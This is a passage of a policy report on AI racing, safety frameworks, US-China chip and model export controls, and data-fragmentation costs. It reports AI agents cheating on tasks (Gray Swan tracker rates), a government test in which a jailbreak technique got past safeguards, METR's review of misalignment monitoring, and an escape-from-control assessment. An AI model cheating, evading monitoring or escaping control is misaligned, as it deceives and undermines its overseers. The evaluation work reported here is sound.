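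The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is more specific about how competitors matter. When the company decides whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers, among other factors, how well other companies protect similar public models. It reasons that if those models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if other developers use the same level of security for similar models. OpenAI's exception is stricter on this point, since matching a careless competitor would not satisfy it.

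Google DeepMind tightened other parts of the framework even as it made allowance for competitors' weaker safeguards. It added harmful manipulation to the dangers it assesses, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the 2026 version also tracks some risks earlier and requires better security against misuse.

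### Shorter tests and overruled warnings

OpenAI has greatly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023, according to reports cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, but some had less than a week for a newer model, o3. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

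OpenAI gave a different explanation for changing its methods. It said new techniques let it improve models with less training and release them more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper studies. Automation can make a short test as good as a longer one used to be, so the number of days spent testing is only a rough measure of how careful a company was. But automation cannot replace every slow test. Anthropic's laboratory trials took so long because they involved real biological work. A few days of testing would also leave outside experts little time to follow up a surprising result.

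In October 2024 Anthropic also extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its level 3 security standard, it narrowed the list of attackers the standard must withstand, excluding employees with regular access to its most sensitive systems. Anthropic argued that such employees were too few to affect the danger much, since the main threat was large numbers of people misusing the model. Neither change is good evidence of a race, because the company gave technical reasons that make sense even without competitors. The timing of the second change still invites suspicion, since relaxing a standard makes it easier to meet.

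Reports in September 2026 raised a more serious concern, that OpenAI executives had set aside internal warnings before models broke into outside systems. If the reports are accurate, more time for testing would not have been enough, because somebody had already seen a problem. We would need to know why the executives went ahead before blaming competition. A launch date chosen to beat a competitor would be strong evidence, but executives could also misjudge the danger at a company with no competitors.

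### Precautions that became stronger

Competition between AI companies has also raised standards. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. Anthropic then developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and a model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It found it could run them at a reasonable cost, and some other companies introduced similar ones.

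California, New York and the EU later required large developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI has published a separate document on how it meets the Californian and European rules, and says some of its internal practices go beyond them. Those extra practices are the most vulnerable to competitive pressure, because a company can abandon them without breaking the law.

The most visible act of restraint came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards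 that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales in a fast-moving market, which would not be expected in a simple race to the bottom. But waiting was probably easier because its AI model was ahead of the trend, and the publicity may have helped the company. The episode fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a lead gives a developer more time for safety. It does not show what Anthropic would have done if a competitor had been about to release an equally capable AI model.

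The 2026 policy also introduced public risk reports, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was true as of July, mostly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

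The review is an improvement in openness because Anthropic let outsiders see unflattering evidence and publish their conclusions. It is less reassuring about the precautions. If the risk is low mainly because models cannot yet do much harm, it will rise as they become more capable unless safeguards improve too.

### American and Chinese developers

Chinese developers have published little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), an opinion column about Chinese AI companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Developers released only 3.6 percent of these models, about 31, with a safety report. That percentage is a poor measure of danger, because most of the releases are probably minor models that don't need a long report. It would also be more informative with a comparable figure for American companies.

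Several Chinese companies did more on safety in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, including tests by independent evaluators, and Thorbecke describes it as the first major Chinese AI company to do so. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, Zhipu reviewed the security of its latest model before releasing it in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials plan to regulate AI more fully. The announcements span only a few weeks, but they are evidence against the common American argument that Chinese companies will never slow down for safety.

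Government tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several models with plainly malicious requests, using a common technique for bypassing safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The gap is too large to dismiss just because the agency belongs to a government that regards China as a rival. But the result is more than a year old and predates DeepSeek's recent steps.

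Independent ratings suggest that nationality is only part of the explanation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta scored in the D range, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. The index rewards companies for publishing their policies, so it may underrate a company that is careful but secretive.

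American models differ from one another even more in tests of behaviour. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
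| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four companies face the same Chinese competitors and the same federal government, so neither can explain why one model cheats almost 80 times as often as another. Google's own two models also have very different cheating rates. The differences probably depend more on how developers train each model and how hard they try to prevent cheating. Cheating on a test task is much less serious than helping to build a weapon, and a model that rarely cheats might still be dangerous in other ways.

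### How experts rate the danger of competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

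One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and use AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest on the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6 percent if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and at about 7 percent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. Both figures are averages of personal judgement, and the uncertainty range for the first is 12.0 to 21.6 percent.

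In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or, at a much lower bar, more than $100 billion in financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also left the "practical efforts" vague, so the experts may have imagined different policies. When all the experts could pick three top concerns from the full list, competition was not in the top five. The study is good evidence that specialists take racing seriously, but it does little to establish the exact chance of disaster.

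### Foreign and domestic competitors

Saeri and colleagues' definition covers both companies and states, so their results cannot show whether the experts were worried about a race between companies or between states. The companies' frameworks are only slightly clearer on this distinction. Anthropic's 2023 exception for a rogue state clearly concerns other countries, but the company dropped the pause for the more general reason that other developers might not stop. OpenAI's exception applies to any "frontier AI model developer", and Google DeepMind compares its models with other public models wherever they come from.

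American companies' closest competitors are mostly one another. The Financial Times named Google, Meta and xAI as sources of the pressure behind OpenAI's shorter tests. Chinese developers were still some months behind, and a company is more likely to hurry a launch when a competitor is level with it than when the competitor is behind. Gan's model also produces a dangerous race among three companies in a single country, with no foreign competitor. Most of the direct pressure on American developers therefore probably comes from inside the United States.

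A Chinese company could still trigger the clauses about competitors. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. If one of these models became able to help novices make biological weapons, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could argue that their own safeguards now achieved less.

Foreign rivalry probably matters more through its effect on governments. Anthropic partly blamed its retreat on a political climate that put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and the main argument for that priority in Washington was competition with China. Without a common rule, each company has to decide alone whether to slow down. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can do so without regulation. By late 2026, several companies had called for a shared slowdown. If those calls are sincere, the companies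 would rather slow down together than keep racing, but fear of China has made it harder for their own government to require a slowdown. Domestic lobbying and distrust of regulation were also obstacles, so it is unclear how much would have changed without a Chinese competitor.

The strongest evidence of direct foreign pressure would be an American company lowering a safeguard and naming a Chinese model as the reason. OpenAI's own conditions require it to publicly acknowledge any change it makes under its exception.

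## The division of markets for chips, data and AI models, 2023 to 2026

Rivalry with China has changed what American companies may sell abroad more clearly than how they test their models. Between 2023 and 2026 the American and Chinese governments restricted trade in AI chips and began to restrict AI models, while most data and software continued to cross borders. Chinese companies lost access to the best American models, but American companies could still download Chinese models freely.

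### Chips

The US export controls of October 2022 did not cover Nvidia's A800 because it exchanged data just slowly enough. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, so a chip could require a licence for its computing power alone. It also limited computing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, with just under half the computing power that required a licence but fast memory, which helps in running a finished model. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, restricted their own exports in 2023, so China then faced controls from US allies as well.

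#### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. About 120 other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, would each have had a default limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, though approved companies could exceed it. The rule also required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models.

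The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest computing centres in friendly ones. But it would have put new barriers between the United States and countries that had no dispute with it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. The government did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

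#### Nvidia's sales to China

US policy on direct chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. The administration reversed the ban in July, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States. The offer did not include Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. From January 2026 officials could review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

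Taking a share of the revenue makes it harder for the US government to argue that the chips are too dangerous to sell. Supporters of selling the H200 to China could answer that it was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and that Chinese companies that buy American chips have less reason to develop their own.

The Chinese government evidently saw that risk too. In the summer of 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. It later restricted imports of the H200, although the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. Several large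 internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason or ruling out a return. The United States had partly reopened the market, but China had kept it mostly closed. Earlier American controls had given Beijing a strong reason to avoid relying on Nvidia, and lifting a control did not restore the trade it had stopped.

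#### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 limits this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

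The threshold is 12 million on the scale of computing power used in the 2022 controls. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the threshold with roughly 760 of them, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Several centres count as one if their operator links them to share work. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them to China. It exempts companies with American headquarters, although their suppliers must report the sales. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in the same country can buy without one. The requirement brings back part of the diffusion rule for fewer countries.

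Smuggling reduces the effect of all these rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

### Data and digital trade

Some decisions eased or preserved transfers of data across borders. In March 2024 China exempted many routine transfers from the security assessments it had introduced in 2022. A company that sends ordinary personal information abroad now needs an assessment only if the data cover more than a million people in a year, ten times the earlier threshold. In September 2025 an EU court rejected a challenge to the third arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, though the challenger appealed.

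The United States moved the other way. In October 2023 it stopped asking for guarantees of free data flows in WTO trade talks, saying it needed room to regulate large technology companies. Since April 2025 it has banned or restricted the transfer of sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia and four other countries. The limits cover, for example, health records on more than 10,000 people or genetic data on more than 100. Its stated concern is espionage, and it does not require companies to keep data in the United States instead of sending them to countries such as France.

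#### The end of the moratorium on digital tariffs

In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. The promise was always temporary, and members renewed it at their ministerial conferences. The last renewal, in Abu Dhabi in 2024, was due to expire by the end of March 2026. WTO decisions need consensus, so a single member can block a renewal.

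India, South Africa and Indonesia had complained for years that the moratorium cost developing countries revenue. They import more digital products than they export, and as films and books moved online, governments lost the duties they used to collect on discs and printed books. Supporters replied that the sums were small and that tariffs would make software more expensive for local businesses. Governments could also charge sales taxes on downloads, as many still do.

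At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent. Negotiators discussed a compromise of about four years, but Brazil would accept only the usual two years, and Turkey also objected. The moratorium lapsed, and members had not restored it by October.

The lapse of the WTO moratorium did not itself create any tariffs. A government that wants one must first decide what to tax and how to value it, and customs officers cannot easily tell whether a stream of encrypted data contains a film, a video call or an answer from an AI model. WTO members never agreed whether the moratorium covered the content of a transmission or only the act of sending it. Many governments have also promised in other trade agreements not to charge such duties. The market has therefore not yet divided, but companies no longer have a worldwide promise that these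 duties won't be charged.

A group of 67 WTO members is pursuing its own agreement on electronic commerce. The 2024 text would ban customs duties on electronic transmissions between participants, and it also covers electronic signatures, online fraud and unwanted messages. It does not guarantee free data flows or forbid data localisation, partly because the United States had dropped those demands. The United States has stayed out of the agreement, and India and others have blocked its addition to the WTO's rulebook, so participants are trying to apply it among themselves for now. That would keep tariffs off much of the world's digital trade but leave in place the barriers that matter more for AI, such as data localisation and security reviews.

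### Access to the strongest models

American developers closed their services to Chinese users before their government required it. OpenAI cut off China, and a year later, in September 2025, Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, could no longer legally use Anthropic's models. Some Chinese companies have also restricted American AI tools. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

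In June 2026 the US government went much further and ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from its Fable and Mythos models, fearing that foreign military intelligence services would misuse them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted its controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards. In early July Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

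The order was short-lived, but it showed customers in allied countries that they could lose access to a model overnight because of a decision in Washington. It also shows that a rule based on nationality is poorly suited to a product that anyone can reach over the internet, whereas a chip exporter at least knows the shipping address.

#### China's limits on its own models

Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Chinese officials had spent a month discussing similar limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Three people familiar with the talks said the discussions covered overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One of them said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Reuters could not establish whether or when any limits would take effect. In April, China had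 already ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

The formal proposal, published on 16 October, was milder than those discussions suggested. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) report a ministry spokesperson's explanation of how the rules would apply to different ways of selling abroad.

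| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model to foreigners through a website, an app or a connection to their software | No export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public, such as a released model or a published paper | No export licence |
| Releases restricted technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Near-automatic licence |
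| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Exports technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code | Banned |

Companies had to start registering some transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Six days later, a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could carry on with business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

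The July report was therefore right that Beijing wanted more control, but by early December China had not cut foreigners off from its best models. It has created a procedure that would make doing so easier, because officials who can approve open releases almost automatically can also start to question them. Public consultation on the proposal ended on 15 November.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the main thing keeping the AI market from splitting. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, an American company can run a copy on its own servers without a contract, a payment or a connection to China, and neither government can take that copy back. Chip controls may even have encouraged Chinese developers to publish, since a company short of chips cannot easily serve millions of foreign users but can let them run the model on their own chips.

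The best evidence of how far these models have spread in America comes from a seven-month investigation by two Republicans who want to limit them, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They collected documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and published the results in November 2026.

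Airbnb told US lawmakers that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so trade statistics would not include this use.

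The three companies were chosen because investigators already suspected that they used Chinese models, so the share of American businesses that do so cannot be estimated from them. The committees also found the use hard to track. But the companies gave ordinary commercial reasons for using the models, mainly price and the freedom to adapt them, and many other firms have the same reasons.

#### The charge of copying

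The chairs also claimed that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The committees cite federal investigations that found Chinese companies had used fake accounts and hidden connections to collect answers from American models on a large scale. In September, American agencies had named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

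China's commerce ministry gave the country's main reply in September, before the House report. It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States punished Chinese companies for distillation (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the American reports but that China's progress came from its own strength in science (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). In August, when the committees asked DoorDash for information, the state-run Global Times quoted Chinese experts who said the inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for Americans (*US lawmakers’ request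 for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

The ministry's point about distillation in general is fair, but it is not a reply to the allegation about fake accounts. It is harder to judge how much of China's progress came from copying. Chinese developers have also published original methods that American researchers use, and a company needs skilled staff and many chips to turn copied answers into a good model. If copying matters as much as the chairs claim, chip controls alone cannot preserve an American lead.

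#### The proposed bans

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the House report's twelve recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Companies would have to list the AI components in their products, and the government would support American open-weight models. The chairs did not propose banning Chinese models from the whole economy, so Airbnb could probably keep its assistant. Congress had not enacted the recommendations by early December.

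The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress later paid small phone companies to remove. The comparison works for the cost of replacement but less well for control, because a network supplier keeps sending updates to its equipment, whereas Alibaba has no access to a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. A developer could still have trained a model to behave badly in rare situations, which ordinary tests might miss. A ban would be hard to enforce, since people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

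The chairs' strongest argument is about safety. They cite an American developer's finding, in September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also mention attacks on large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models from American offices would not stop attackers from using them. Only developers could do that, by withholding the weights, and China's proposed export controls could let its government require them to.

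### Europe's own computing capacity

Europe depends on foreign suppliers for nearly every layer of the technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about 70 percent of the cloud services that Europeans buy, and most of the AI chips in European data centres come from Nvidia. In early 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a handful of AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven, for about €30 billion. She said it would need at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological sovereignty. Later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030.

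Building computing centres in Europe does not divide the market, because Europeans can still buy from whomever they like. The market would divide if governments then required hospitals or banks to use European suppliers. The centres would not make Europe independent either, because they will need American chips for years. A company that lost access to Fable in June 2026 would also have needed another good model to run on those chips. The French developer Mistral offers one alternative and Chinese open-weight models are another, so a European government worried about dependence on the United States may become more open to China.

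### Whether division makes AI safer

Supporters of chip controls argue that a lead over China gives American developers time to be careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made this argument for years, though his company also gains if Chinese competitors lack chips. The argument is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead allows more safety. Opponents think controls convince China that it is in a race, push it to build its own supply chain and destroy the trust that a safety agreement would need.

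#### Evidence that controls buy time

The controls have probably helped to keep American companies ahead. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, credits them with this but notes that Chinese companies have found workarounds. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But American companies also have more capital and started earlier, so the controls cannot explain their whole lead.

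A lead in AI helps only if someone uses the extra time. Mythos Preview is the best example of this, because selected organisations could repair their software before a similar model was freely available. If the American developer's assessment of Zhipu's model is right, they had about five months. That is useful for fixing known flaws but short for solving harder problems, such as telling whether an AI system is hiding its aims.

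American companies did not use even those five months in full. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with added safeguards, about three months before Zhipu's model appeared. Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so chip controls on China did not slow them. In the theoretical model, the lead belongs to a single developer that can decide to go slower, but a national lead is shared by competing developers. To use that lead for caution, the United States government would have to require caution from all of them, and by late 2026 it had not.

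Controls on models have had a more direct effect on safety. The government allowed foreigners to use Fable only after Anthropic had added safeguards, so the export control worked much like a pre-sale safety test. China's proposed ban on exporting tools that write malicious code has a similar aim. The commerce ministry says such tools could endanger security if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained them, and that it wants to keep AI under human control. Both governments also had strategic motives, but these cases show that export controls can raise safety standards.

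#### Evidence that controls sharpen rivalry

China has retaliated against American controls more than once. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China said it would require licences for foreign goods that contain even small amounts of its rare earths, metals needed for magnets and chipmaking equipment. Three weeks later the two presidents met and each side suspended its measure for a year. The episode supports the opponents' view that one control leads to another, but it shows that governments can suspend controls quickly when both are losing money.

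Withholding models seems to have had a similar effect. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos against China, and the founder of a large Chinese security company said that the country needed its own version. Chinese developers would probably have tried to build one anyway, since defenders everywhere want to find flaws in their own software. But being denied access gave them another reason to hurry and their government a reason not to slow them down.

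Lower-level contact between the two countries has suffered. In July 2026 Chinese technology companies refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress, which observers saw as a sign of new caution in Beijing (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The delegation arrived while the United States was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, so the dispute over copying may have mattered more than the chip controls, which were almost four years old by then.

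Chip controls have not ended cooperation between China and the United States. The two countries agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons in November 2024, two years after the first broad controls. In September 2026, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, the same month in which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying. Nobody can say whether they would have agreed on more without the controls. Easing the controls did not produce obvious goodwill, since Beijing responded to the H200 offer by limiting imports.

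#### What each side can see

Division also affects how much rivals know about each other's models. The American government could test the hacking abilities of Zhipu's model because the company had published it. Chinese officials had no such access to Mythos and had to rely on what Anthropic and others disclosed. In a trust dilemma, countries find restraint harder when they know less about each other's models.

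Open-weight models reduce that ignorance, but they also make dangerous abilities available to anyone who downloads them. If China stopped publishing its strongest models, criminals would find it harder to get them, but American testers would lose their best view of what Chinese developers can do. Inspectors trusted by both governments could examine a model without making it public, but the two governments would have to agree to the inspections.

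## Estimates of what fragmentation costs, 2021 to 2026

Economists estimate the cost of a divided market by adding a barrier to a model of the world economy and comparing output with and without it. Their estimates range from 0.2 to 7 percent of world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Most are for divisions much deeper than the barriers on chips, data and AI models in force by December 2026, so they are better for comparing kinds of division than for forecasting actual losses.

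### Rules on sending data abroad

OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) sorts national rules on cross-border data into four categories:

- Category 0: no rules, usually because the country has no privacy law.
- Category 1: open safeguards, under which companies choose how to protect the data they send and answer for any misuse.
- Category 2: pre-authorised safeguards, under which a public authority approves destination countries or standard contracts in advance, as in the EU.
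- Category 3: approval case by case, as with China's security assessments.

In the model, these rules can make exporting more expensive, but safeguards can also increase sales because customers trust companies to protect their data. Rules that require local storage add the cost of using domestic data centres.

The economists estimated the cost of exporting by comparing countries' trade between 2014 and 2018 with their scores on an OECD index of barriers to digital trade, allowing for distance, language and similar factors. Moving from safeguards to case-by-case approval raises a country's score by 0.04. For information and communication services, the estimated coefficient is −9.48, so this move multiplies exports relative to domestic sales by exp(−9.48 × 0.04), or 0.68, a fall of 32 percent. The economists calculated that trade costs would have to rise by 12 percent for data and information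 services, and 16 percent for telecommunications, to have the same effect.

This method may overstate the effect of data rules. The same calculation for agriculture gives a fall of 33 percent, although a grain exporter sends far less data abroad than a software company. Countries with strict digital rules probably have other trade barriers too, and the index may reflect their effects.

#### The value of trust

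Trade statistics do not measure trust, so the economists asked companies about it in an online questionnaire, which 85 companies in 32 economies completed in May and June 2022. On average, the companies expected open safeguards to raise their data management costs by 9.5 percent and their sales by 13.5 percent. They expected pre-authorised safeguards to raise costs by nearly 11 percent and sales by 12.5 percent.

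The economists divided the expected rise in sales by the expected rise in costs, then multiplied the result by their estimates of trade costs. With the averages for open safeguards, the ratio is about 1.4, so a rule that raised trade costs by 10 percent would also raise sales by about 14 percent. The method is rough. The cost answers cover only data management, which makes up about 11 percent of these companies' expenses, while the sales answers cover everything they sell. About a third of the companies said they did not know the costs or benefits. The OECD acknowledges that the sample is not representative, since three-quarters of the companies were large and 25 were Japanese.

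#### Four scenarios

| What governments do | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All require case-by-case approval (full closure) | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| Western and Eastern blocs require it for data sent to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| All drop their rules on data flows | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| All adopt open or pre-authorised safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |

If world GDP is roughly $120 trillion, full closure would cost about $5.4 trillion a year. The economists assigned countries to the two blocs based on their voting records at the United Nations and left non-aligned countries out of both. They estimate the cost of this split at more than 1 percent of GDP in their summary, but at 0.94 percent in their detailed results.

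Both closure and the absence of rules reduce GDP in this model, but the evidence is stronger for closure. Closure would reduce GDP by 2.72 percent through higher trade costs alone, and lost trust adds the rest of the loss. Dropping all rules would raise GDP by 1.28 percent if trust did not matter, but the loss of trust subtracts about 2.2 points. If the true effect of trust were a little under 60 percent of the estimate, dropping the rules would leave GDP unchanged. The claim that the world is poorer without data rules therefore depends on the trust estimate, which is based on 85 companies' guesses about their sales.

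In the results for local storage, requiring companies everywhere to keep a domestic copy of their data barely changes world GDP if they can still send the data abroad. Adding a ban on sending it abroad lowers world GDP by 0.56 percent if the ban covers only finance, telecommunications and computer services, and by 4.63 percent if it covers the whole economy. A government that wants its inspectors to have access to company records can therefore require a copy at little economic cost, but most of the localisation measures in the OECD's count also ban transfers.

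### Technological decoupling

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, simulates raising barriers between rival "hubs" until at least 95 percent of the high-tech trade between them disappears. It simulates each split twice, once with other countries still able to trade with every hub and once with each required to join the hub it traded with most.

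In this model, countries lose exports and cheap imports, workers and capital move into industries where they produce less, and companies learn less from foreign research. Using research spending and how often patents cite foreign inventions, Cerdeiro and colleagues estimated that this learning added about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading countries between 2000 and 2013. They assumed that it would stop between hubs for eight years and then recover over three, but that countries would never make up the lost growth.

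Together, these losses reach about 5 percent of GDP in many economies. Helge Berger, who headed the IMF's China mission, put the worldwide cost of US-China tariffs at about 0.4 percent of GDP, according to Bloomberg's *IMF's Berger warns China tech decoupling would slash global GDP* (2021). The table gives the long-run change in output from the movement of workers and capital alone.

| Hubs that split | Other countries must choose? | China | United States | South Korea | Germany | Mexico |
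|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
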